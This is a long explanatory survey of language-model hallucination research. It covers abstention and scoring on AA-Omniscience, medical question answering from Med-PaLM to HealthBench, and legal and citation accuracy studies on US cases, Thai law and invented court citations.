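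The best model in the table depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses $p$ points, Opus 5.5 scores about $65-17p$, Carbon $58-5p$ and Argon $48-2p$. With less rounded figures, Opus 5.5 scores highest when $p$ is below roughly 0.6, Carbon when $p$ is between roughly 0.6 and 4, and Argon when $p$ is above roughly 4. In terms of the threshold $t$, Argon suits someone who wants an answer only when it has at least about an 80% chance of being right, and Opus 5.5 suits someone who would accept a chance slightly below 40%.

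### Two hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon

Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon at high effort on version 1.1 of the test, while Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports 4.2% on the same version. The 11% figure is correct. With 58% accuracy, a rate of 4.2% would give Carbon an index of about 56 instead of the published 54.

The 4.2% almost certainly belongs to Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, also on version 1.1. It matches Argon's published rate of 4% and index of 46. Voss also calls it the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, and Argon, which answers 48% correctly, is the model that fits.

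In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave a third figure for Argon's hallucination rate, 15% with 50% accuracy, on the original questions. Within a month, the rate had dropped to 4% on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed between the two versions, from 51% to 50%, so the new questions can't simply have made every model guess less. Part of Argon's drop may come from the correction of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a grader marks a correct reply as an error, and a few such cases matter much more to a model that makes few errors of its own. Google may also have changed the model. Whatever the cause, a drop this large is a good reason not to compare hallucination rates across versions.

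### Are the tests or the training to blame?

Leaderboards can encourage guessing only by influencing developers, who may choose between versions of a model by their test scores or train with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues' argument is therefore about why developers train as they do, and it doesn't rule out causes within training that are unrelated to leaderboards. Two of these came up earlier: example answers containing facts the model hasn't learned, and reward models that score unfamiliar claims too highly.

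AA-Omniscience offers some evidence that scoring isn't the only reason models guess. It penalizes wrong answers and tells models to abstain when unsure, yet Opus 5.5 and both versions of Astra still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that one test among many gives a developer little reason to retrain.

That incentive has started to change. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models, and Artificial Analysis splits this into 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Consider a model with accuracy $c$ and hallucination rate $h$ that attempts one more question instead of abstaining. A little calculus shows that this raises its ranking score only if the chance of being right is above

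$$\frac{1}{3-2c-h}$$

The threshold is about 58% for Carbon and about 84% for Opus 5.5. It is so high for Opus 5.5 partly because each additional correct answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the remaining errors count for more. A model now loses points for blind guessing on this part of the ranking, but another part, a set of 1,000 difficult questions named HLE-Diamond, still gives no credit for abstaining.

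The Gemini models show that a developer can make a model abstain far more often while keeping it near the top of such a ranking. They don't show how Google did it, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of tuning because they are finished products with different pretraining. Experiments that change only the reward for abstaining are better evidence of that effect.

### Answers that change from day to day

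Someone who asks a chatbot a question once usually gets a confident answer and can't tell that it might have been different the day before. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in 2026 by asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of these questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

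Many answers were accurate and stable, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The checkers found clear inconsistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer. More often, models presented out-of-date figures or policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. These errors would be hard to catch by asking again, because a model can repeat them every day.

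A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so its answers can be expected to change occasionally. If it has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of the other days, it has only about a 50% chance of being right every day for ten weeks. Answers can also change because developers update the chatbot, or because it searches the web and may find a different page. So a changed answer doesn't prove that the model was unsure, but it does mean at least one of the two answers deserved less confidence than a user would have given it.

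## Do the gains carry over to medicine?

Instruction tuning on general tasks barely raised a large model's score on medical exam questions, and the tuned model still gave incomplete and sometimes dangerous answers to questions from the public. Training on 40 example answers from clinicians fixed most of the omissions, but it did not reduce the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content. Exam scores then rose quickly, mostly because general models improved. Extra training on medical text usually added little. In 2025 tests of longer health conversations, models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

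### A record exam score

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, on seven sets of medical questions, which the paper groups under the name MultiMedQA. Four are multiple-choice: MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; the medical subjects in MMLU; and PubMedQA, which supplies a research paper's abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe. The other three contain questions from the public that need written answers. One of them, HealthSearchQA, consists of common web searches such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

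Flan-PaLM got 67.6% of the MedQA questions right. The previous record, 50.3%, belonged to PubMedGPT, a much smaller model trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts. Very little of the 17-point improvement came from instruction tuning:

| Model and prompt | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| PubMedGPT | 50.3% |
| PaLM, five worked examples | 58.9% |
| Flan-PaLM, five worked examples | 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM, most common of 11 answers | 67.6% |

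PaLM had already beaten the record by 8.6 points. Instruction tuning added 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,273 questions, which could easily be chance. The last 7.3 points came from self-consistency, in which the researchers sampled 11 explanations for each question and took the most common answer. They used it only on Flan-PaLM in these comparisons, and PaLM might have gained just as much.

Tuning helped smaller models more. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 25.7% on MedQA, about chance for four options, and its tuned version scored 35.4%. The largest model's PubMedQA score rose from 55.0% to 79.0%, but PubMedQA is a closed-domain task, so that gain reflects reading the abstract and answering in the right form, and is weak evidence of better recall.

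Disagreement between sampled answers also helped identify errors. The researchers drew 41 answers to each question and withheld the model's reply when too few of them agreed. With 45% of replies withheld, the model was right on 82.5% of the rest. Withholding replies reduced wrong answers from about a third of all questions to about 10%, but it also reduced right answers from about two thirds to 45%.

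### What clinicians found in the long answers

A multiple-choice test can't show what a model would leave out of a written answer, so Singhal and colleagues had a panel of clinicians write answers to 140 questions from the three public collections. Nine other clinicians then graded these answers and the models' answers without knowing who or what had written them.

Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus. Nearly half left out important information. About 30% could have harmed someone who acted on them, and 11% could have caused death, a life-threatening injury or other severe harm.

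Many of Flan-PaLM's omissions probably come from its training on academic datasets, which tend to have short answers. Someone who has coughed up blood needs a longer one that covers the possible causes, the warning signs and how soon to see a doctor.

### A prefix learned from 40 examples

Finetuning all of Flan-PaLM on medical answers would have taken a lot of computing and many hours of clinicians' time. The researchers developed a method that needs less of both, called instruction prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a short prefix to put before the prompt.

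A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The learned prefix, called a soft prompt, is a sequence of 100 such vectors that don't have to correspond to any real words. After it comes an ordinary prompt with instructions, worked examples and the question. Training looks for the prefix $P$ that makes the clinicians' answers most probable:

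$$\min_P\ -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|}\log \pi_\phi\left(y^\star_t \mid P,\,x,\,y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

This is the supervised finetuning loss with $P$ added, where $x$ is the ordinary prompt and $y^\star$ is the clinician's answer. Unlike in supervised finetuning, the model's weights $\phi$ stay fixed and only $P$ changes. Each vector has 18,432 numbers, so training adjusted about 1.84 million numbers, compared with 540 billion weights in the model.

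Five clinicians wrote the example answers. They dropped questions for which they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because nobody knows it, which left 40 examples. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, or 160 passes through the set. The researchers tried several training settings, kept the version whose answers a clinician ranked best, and named it Med-PaLM.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reported these results for the 140 questions:

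| Clinicians' judgement of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Has incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

On the first three measures, Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians. The forty answers it was tuned on contain few facts, so Flan-PaLM must already have had most of the information it had been leaving out. A preliminary experiment supports this, since the method that greatly improved written answers did not measurably improve exam scores. With a prefix learned from multiple-choice examples, the model scored 67.2% on MedQA, slightly below the 67.6% it had scored without one.

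### Incorrect content did not fall

The share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% for Flan-PaLM to 18.7% for Med-PaLM. The difference is about four answers out of 140, too few to show that Med-PaLM was worse, but there is no sign of improvement either. Only about two of the clinicians' answers had the same fault. The preprint also separates minor problems from those of great clinical significance, which appeared in 8.3% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's and none of the clinicians'.

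On a related measure, graders found evidence of incorrectly recalled knowledge in 23.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 16.9% of Med-PaLM's and 3.6% of clinicians'. The difference between the two models could also be due to chance.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes. That may be why Med-PaLM did no better than Flan-PaLM on this measure, but length can't explain the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians. In a later comparison on the same 140 questions, the median answer was about 566 characters for Med-PaLM and 338 for physicians. If clinicians had written answers as long as Med-PaLM's, with their usual rate of mistakes per character, only about 2.3% of their answers would have had incorrect content.

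The choice of examples may have contributed. The clinicians threw out questions without a good answer, which removed cases that could have taught the model to answer "I don't know." The procedure also had no step for checking which facts Flan-PaLM had already learned, and Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 suggest that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. The Med-PaLM experiments didn't test either explanation.

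Long answers could still omit an important warning. Asked how to stop diarrhoea, a physician advised against taking Imodium if the cause was an infection. Med-PaLM's answer was about three times as long and covered fluids, electrolytes, suitable foods and when to see a doctor, but it didn't mention Imodium. The researchers used this pair to illustrate a physician's answer that graders had considered incomplete.

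These ratings are fairly rough, because only one clinician graded each answer and judgements of possible harm are subjective. The test questions also came from the same collections as the 40 examples, so Med-PaLM might do worse on other kinds of questions.

### Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2, with one exception

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. It used a newer base model, PaLM 2, and this time the researchers finetuned the model itself. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the training data had about 193,000 multiple-choice exam questions and only 64 written answers. The written answers made up a quarter of the training mixture, so each one appeared roughly 1,000 times as often as an average exam question.

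In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) had physicians compare Med-PaLM 2's answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 questions from the public. The physicians who wrote answers had no time limit and could look things up, but the graders still favoured Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine measures. In 72.9% of comparisons, they thought its answer better reflected the medical consensus. They were also less likely to think that its answers left out important information or could cause harm than the physicians' answers.

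The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, on which the physicians' answers did better. Med-PaLM 2 wasn't clearly better than its predecessor either. Graders comparing the two models thought Med-PaLM 2's answer had more such content 18.4% of the time and Med-PaLM's 21.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the problem may be padding, since the measure covers irrelevant material as well as errors. On the 140-question set, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters, more than twice the physicians' median.

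Length may also have helped Med-PaLM 2 on the other measures, since raters tend to prefer longer answers. Physicians are much better able than crowdworkers to notice a medical error, but a longer answer can still seem better informed to them.

The differences were harder to establish when graders scored each answer separately. The preprint reported that Med-PaLM 2 was significantly better than Med-PaLM on three measures, including incorrectly recalled knowledge. In the published version, no difference on the 140 questions remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Med-PaLM 2's improvement was much clearer on questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, where graders rated 90.6% of its answers as having a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% of Med-PaLM's.

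Doctors also tried Med-PaLM 2 on real questions from patient care. Specialists had sent these questions to a consultation service, which normally analyses patient records and writes a report. For this pilot, the model used a search tool to find relevant research and based its claims on what it found. Specialists preferred its answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, while generalists liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. Both also considered the model's answers as safe as the physicians'.

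This is encouraging for retrieval, but the comparison with physicians can't separate its contribution from that of the underlying model or its medical finetuning.

### General models caught up on exams

Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score was 86.5%, from a version finetuned only on that test's training questions. GPT-4's base model scored 86.1% with five worked examples in its prompt, and OpenAI has not described any special medical training for it. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review, reports that GPT-4 later scored above 90%.

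Given the same number of examples, GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training did worse than the base model on eight of the nine multiple-choice tests in Singhal and colleagues' comparison and equally well on the ninth. It scored 81.4% on MedQA. Most of the gaps between the two models were small. Post-training therefore wasn't the source of GPT-4's high exam scores, though these results don't show that the model had lost medical knowledge.

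Memorised questions could inflate scores like these. The Google researchers found long passages from only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions in PaLM 2's training text, but they could not run the same check on GPT-4.

Other developers tried to improve open models by continuing their pretraining on medical text, such as research papers from PubMed. Many reported gains, but often without a fair comparison with the original general model. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. Some of those general models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison isolates the effect of the medical training.

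Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's score, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples on a set of practice questions, then used the best combination on the test. They counted a difference as a win or loss only if it was statistically significant. The table shows how often the medical model did better, the same or worse:

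| Questions and method | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples in prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after finetuning both models | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after finetuning both models | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), found almost the same pattern for medical knowledge with seven models. Medical models led more consistently when the researchers finetuned both models in a comparison on a test's own training questions, but by only 1.6 percentage points on average. On clinical notes, which are closer to a doctor's everyday work, there was almost no difference.

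An unfair prompt can reverse a result, as it did for Clinical-Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 70B. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 on none of 11 medical-knowledge tests and lost on four. When both used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, it won on six and lost on none. The difference between prompt formats could be as small as writing "**Question**=" before a question instead of "### Question:". Across all the medical-knowledge tests, without examples in the prompt, choosing a prompt to suit only the medical model and ignoring statistical uncertainty raised the medical models' win rate from 9.0% to 74.2%.

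Some of the medical models' wins probably came from learning to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 70B on seven of eight clinical-note tests. But Llama 2 70B was a base model, while Clinical-Camel's training had included conversations. When three of those tests were repeated with examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won none and lost two. Med42-v1, another medical version of Llama 2 70B, still won two of the three, so medical adaptation helped in some cases.

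Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already have read much of the same medical text during pretraining. Their study covers only multiple-choice and similar questions, so it can't rule out that medical training improves written answers, as it clearly did for Med-PaLM. But that improvement may mostly have made up for shortcomings from Flan-PaLM's general training. Singhal and colleagues cite a study by Ayers and colleagues in which graders rated ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from a social media forum above physicians' for both quality and empathy. ChatGPT had no special medical training, so a model can give long answers that compare well with a doctor's without it.

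### Conversations about health

An exam question usually gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, along with a list of options that includes the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether blood in their phlegm is serious may give no other details. To answer well, the chatbot may need to ask how much blood there was or whether the person is short of breath, and exam scores don't measure whether it would.

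OpenAI's HealthBench tests this more directly, using 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking missing context.

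A high average can hide a serious problem when many people use the same system. If 10,000 people consult a chatbot about an emergency and it answers 98% of them correctly, 200 get a bad answer. GPT-3 showed an early sign of a similar weakness in a study by Levine and colleagues. It diagnosed 48 written cases almost as well as physicians, but was closer to laypeople at judging how urgently each patient needed care.

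HealthBench still grades only the model's replies. A patient also has to mention the right symptoms, understand the answer and decide what to do, so a chatbot with excellent medical knowledge can fail to help. The Med-PaLM studies didn't test these steps either. Five laypeople rated answers to the 140 questions and judged 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's helpful, compared with 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the clinicians'. But they were reading about other people's problems, and in the consultation pilot, doctors both asked the questions and judged the answers. To find out whether a chatbot helps patients make better decisions, researchers need a trial in which people describe symptoms in their own words and choose what to do next, with a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot.

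## Do the gains carry over to law and other specialised fields?

The gains carry over unevenly. In 2024, leading chat models gave false answers to most questions about ordinary US court cases. The best models of late 2026 almost never invent a statute, but even with search tools they get only about half of one set of hard legal research questions completely right. Some smaller models still invent a lot of law, and extra training on legal or Thai text has taught them little actual law. In research and medicine, models with search usually cite real sources, but those sources often don't support the claims. These studies mostly test finished products, so they are better evidence of how reliable tuned models are than of what tuning changed.

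### Questions about US court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on random samples of cases from each level of the US federal courts. They asked 14 kinds of question, ranging from which court decided a case to what its central holding was (the legal rule the case stands for).

The researchers could check answers to nine kinds of question against existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

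On the questions with records, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These are GPT-4's rates on four tasks:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | – |
| What was the central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

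The first row exaggerates the difference between courts, because the citation in the prompt reveals the level of the court, and there is only one Supreme Court, compared with 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts. The third row is more worrying, because a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made hallucination much more common. When asked for a quotation from a district court opinion, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 0% of the time without examples and 100% of the time with them. Dahl and colleagues did not count abstentions as hallucinations, so the model had almost certainly been declining to answer until the examples showed that an answer was expected. Schulman worried that finetuning on demonstrations would have the same effect.

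The researchers also asked about things that never happened. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of non-existent Supreme Court dissents and 84% of those in the courts of appeals. It also gave a year of overruling for 53% of Supreme Court decisions that the court had never overruled. Llama 2 rejected nearly all of these premises, but often by denying that a real case or judge existed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that accepting false premises is especially dangerous for people without lawyers, who may base their questions on popular misconceptions about the law.

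### Legal research with search tools

Companies that sell legal research tools responded with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first searches a database and then adds the documents it finds to the model's prompt. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." To test such promises, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. An answer was incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked proper citations. The last column follows from the others:

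| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Ask Practical Law AI's low overall rate is misleading, because nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. It searched only articles by the company's lawyers, which often didn't cover the question.

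A tool can link to a real case and still misstate it. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision about repaying a fraudulent loan, but stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which may partly explain its higher error rate.

These results date from spring 2024, and newer systems have done better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal AI products on 200 US legal research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another, so the legal products had at most a small advantage over ChatGPT.

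*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions and listed the items a correct answer to each must contain, about nine on average. An answer passes only if it includes every item and all its cited sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models from the first half of 2026, passed on 42.9% of questions with search tools and 8.7% without them.

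With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with tools and 63.0% without, so it usually had most of the answer. But across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one item that the attorneys considered most important. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them conflicting, were harder for every model.

Scores have risen since then. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, and three other models tied for second with 55.29%. On the benchmark's 208-question test set, these scores correspond to 116 and 115 correct answers, a difference of one question.

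### Thai law and the effect of specialised training

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. It can show how models handle a smaller legal system in another language, which English-language tests of US law can't. Each model answered first without access to the statutes, then with a tool for searching them, then with the relevant sections supplied. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric.

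Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with search. It cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them existed. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 sections it cited. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 0.95 and 3.92 from memory. One of them, Nemotron 3 Nano, invented 44% of the sections it cited.

Models can cite sections that exist but are the wrong ones. Even with search, the proprietary models' citations matched the sections the courts relied on with an F1 score of only 0.46 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. This is partly because the models cited more sections than the courts did, which lost them few marks under the bar examiners' rubric.

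The researchers also compared models before and after further training on Thai or legal text. The starting models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the comparison isolates the specialised training. These are scores on the full set of 1,670 questions:

| Model | From memory | With search | Sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 1.22 | 1.66 | 2.71 |
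| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | 1.69 | 2.50 | 3.49 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal, 30B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 2.08 | 3.31 | 4.27 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | 2.05 | 2.94 | 4.26 |

The smaller SEA-LION improved on Nemotron 3 Nano, but it gained more when given the law than when answering from memory. The larger SEA-LION did not improve. OpenThai 2.0 Legal started from a close relative of Nemotron 3 Nano with nearly identical scores, and it scored worse than that starting model on all three measures. It never used the search tool, although the tool had helped the starting model. Specialised training can evidently damage a general skill that matters more than the few facts the training adds.

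*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and search method on EU data-protection law in English and a national civil code in French. With a simple keyword search, 20% of GPT-5's English answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 8% of its French ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30% in English and 46% in French. With a different search method, both models did better in French. These results don't show that either language is harder, because the English and French questions covered different laws and GPT-5's English answers made more than twice as many claims. Isolating the effect of language would require asking the same questions in several languages.

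Search can also find the right law in the wrong version. In a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister died. The law at the time gave siblings no right to the money, though a later amendment did. A model awarded her the money when given the amended text, but agreed with the court when given the older one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed. When an amendment had changed the rule at issue, supplying the current text lowered open-weight models' scores by 0.45 points on average. The models still mostly cited the right section numbers, so checking citations alone would have missed the problem.

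### Invented cases in court

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings in which lawyers or people representing themselves cited invented cases. They also had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked over 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented or paired one case's name with another's reference fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so there are more citations to check.

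Court decisions seem harder to recall than statutes, so the near-perfect results on Thai statutes don't prove that the latest models have solved this problem. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the precedents cited in older models' essays were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws.

Court records show that opponents, clerks and judges must search for cases that don't exist, and that courts have fined filers or referred lawyers to the bar for discipline. Specialised tools don't remove the risk. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

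The number of known court cases involving AI hallucinations has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted about 712 decisions worldwide by the end of 2025 in a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. By April 2026 the database had more than 1,300, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* cited a public tracker with 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026.

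We can't calculate an error rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-drafted documents one year and 100,000 the next, and the share with an invented case fell from 5% to 1%, the number of filings with invented cases would still double, from 500 to 1,000. The counts also miss every invented case that no judge noticed. Charlotin doesn't try to track all fake citations, and includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

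AI can help check citations, but it raises many false alarms. On Liu and colleagues' test set, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the bad citations. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cited sources support what models write. It used 950 initial questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test was prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

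For each answer in law, medicine and research, an automatic judge extracted up to five claims and looked for their sources online, opening the full text where necessary. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, its details were wrong or it didn't support the claim. One model, for example, cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge failed the whole response if it used a package or function that didn't exist.

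The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models from late 2025. They are shares of checked claims, except for programming, where they are shares of responses:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
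| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Search helped greatly with research and medical questions, but not with GPT-5.2's answers on law or Opus 4.5's on programming. It was better at preventing bad references than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the model's sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because models often couldn't open PDFs of papers.

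A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so these aren't rates of false statements. The judge's decisions matched those of two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

Mistakes could also recur later in a conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again. Programming was an exception, with fewer errors in later turns, probably because the requests became narrower.

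Scientific citations show the same difference between inventing a source and misusing one. *HalluHard* found problems with 92.6% of GPT-5 mini's claims about research, but *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the model fabricated 11.4% of its academic references, the lowest rate among ten models. The highest was 56.8%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two studies used different prompts, but a model that mostly names real papers can still get their contents wrong.

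In programming, newer models don't necessarily invent fewer packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that they invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in a 2024 study invented 3.59%. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

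### Why specialised questions are harder

The best-supported explanation is that many specialised facts appear only rarely in pretraining text. Dahl and colleagues found that, among Supreme Court cases alone, errors by three of the four models dropped sharply for the most prominent tenth. This is better evidence than the comparison between courts, where the possible answers change with the level of the court. But rarity doesn't explain everything. The models did worst on the appeals court in Washington, DC, which is among the most influential, and GPT-4o invented fewer cases than GPT-3.5 even though it cited much more obscure ones.

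Models may give more false answers about subjects that appeared rarely in their training data than about subjects that never appeared. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often about the invented ones and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. This fits the earlier finding that a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question.

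Larger models and search have both improved answers about rare facts. Fable 5.1 scored higher on Thai law from memory than any open-weight model did with search. Opus 4.8 passed nearly five times as many US research questions with tools as without them.

A second possible cause is that tuning data contains few specialist questions. Training on such questions added little on Thai law or in Jeong and colleagues' medical comparisons, which suggests that this isn't the main reason models lack specialised knowledge. Such training may matter more for how a model answers, since Med-PaLM's 40 examples made its answers more complete but not more correct. Search doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to use it. Six of the 33 models scored lower on Thai law with the search tool than without it, and four of them never used it.

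Raters may also reward bad specialist answers because they can't check them. *HalluHard*'s two annotators, both postgraduate students, needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims about research papers, or about five minutes per claim. Someone comparing two long answers for a preference dataset is unlikely to spend that long, and InstructGPT's labellers generally skipped subjects they didn't know. Even attorneys with a written list of criteria agreed with one another only about 83% of the time in Drozdov and colleagues' study. But none of these studies trained one model on experts' preferences and another on laypeople's, so the evidence that poor checking caused the errors is indirect. Stronger models have reduced the work of checking, at least when experts have already written the criteria. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of attorneys on 87.4% of items.

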